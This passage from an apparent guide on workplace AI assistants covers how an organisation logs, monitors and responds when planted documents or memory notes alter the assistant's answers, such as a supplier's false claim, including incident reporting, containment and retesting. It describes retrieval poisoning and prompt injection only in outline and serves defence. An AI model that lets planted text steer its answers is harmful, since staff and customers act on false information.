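A log shows who received an answer but not who acted on it. A manager who received a recommendation may have ignored it, while a colleague who never used the assistant may have relied on a forwarded copy. The organisation can trace this more easily if its purchase files record which AI answers contributed to a decision. Otherwise it has to ask people, who may not remember.

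Such a log is sensitive because employees ask assistants about illnesses, grievances and difficult colleagues, and retrieved passages may contain confidential prices from several suppliers. Staff who think their managers read every question may switch to private accounts, which the company can't log.

Reading the log routinely would also take a lot of time and would find little. Suppose staff receive 2,000 answers a day and a reviewer checks a random 20 of them. At ten minutes each, that takes more than three hours a day. If five of the 2,000 answers contain C's false claim, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

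It therefore seems sensible to keep records automatically but read them only when there is a reason, and to use test questions for routine monitoring. The company can limit access to a few investigators and log each search they make. It can also save space and reduce exposure by storing a document's identifier and version instead of its full text, provided it keeps the old versions. It still needs full copies of web pages, as in the citation audit.

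Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. A short period protects staff better, but a planted note can influence an answer months after it entered memory. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations after a few months and keep the identifiers, memory changes and model versions for longer. The team would still be able to find affected decisions, though not always the exact wording of an answer.

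### When somebody reports an altered answer

The NCSC expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk, so organisations will need incident plans whatever products they use. NIST's guidance on AI security is still unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. The comment period has closed, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile builds on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which already covers detection, response and recovery. A company can use that framework now without waiting for the final profile.

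Staff need a simple way to report an answer that seems wrong, and the report should include the original conversation. If they only describe what they remember, or ask the AI again and send the new answer, the report may lack useful evidence. They should also be able to say, without fear of blame, that they acted on the answer. Otherwise, the company may not find out until much later.

The team should then limit the damage while it investigates. It can move the suspect document out of the searchable store, keep a copy, and tell buyers not to use the assistant for supplier comparisons for now. It should send everyone who received the claim a correction that states what was false, because a vague notice about "AI issues" won't help them review their decisions. Customers may need a correction too. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible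 for misleading information from its chatbot even though its website had the correct information elsewhere.

The team should send the provider the exact question, the times, the model version and how many of the runs gave the altered answer. OpenAI closed the report on false support numbers as not reproducible, and a record of altered answers in 6 of 20 runs over four days is harder to dismiss than one screenshot. The team should be careful about accusing C, because proof that a document changed the answer doesn't show who wrote the document or whether the author knew it was false.

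After the clean-up, the team should ask the original question again under the same conditions, enough times to detect the problem it found before. It can then add the question to the weekly set, because the same false page may reappear at another address.
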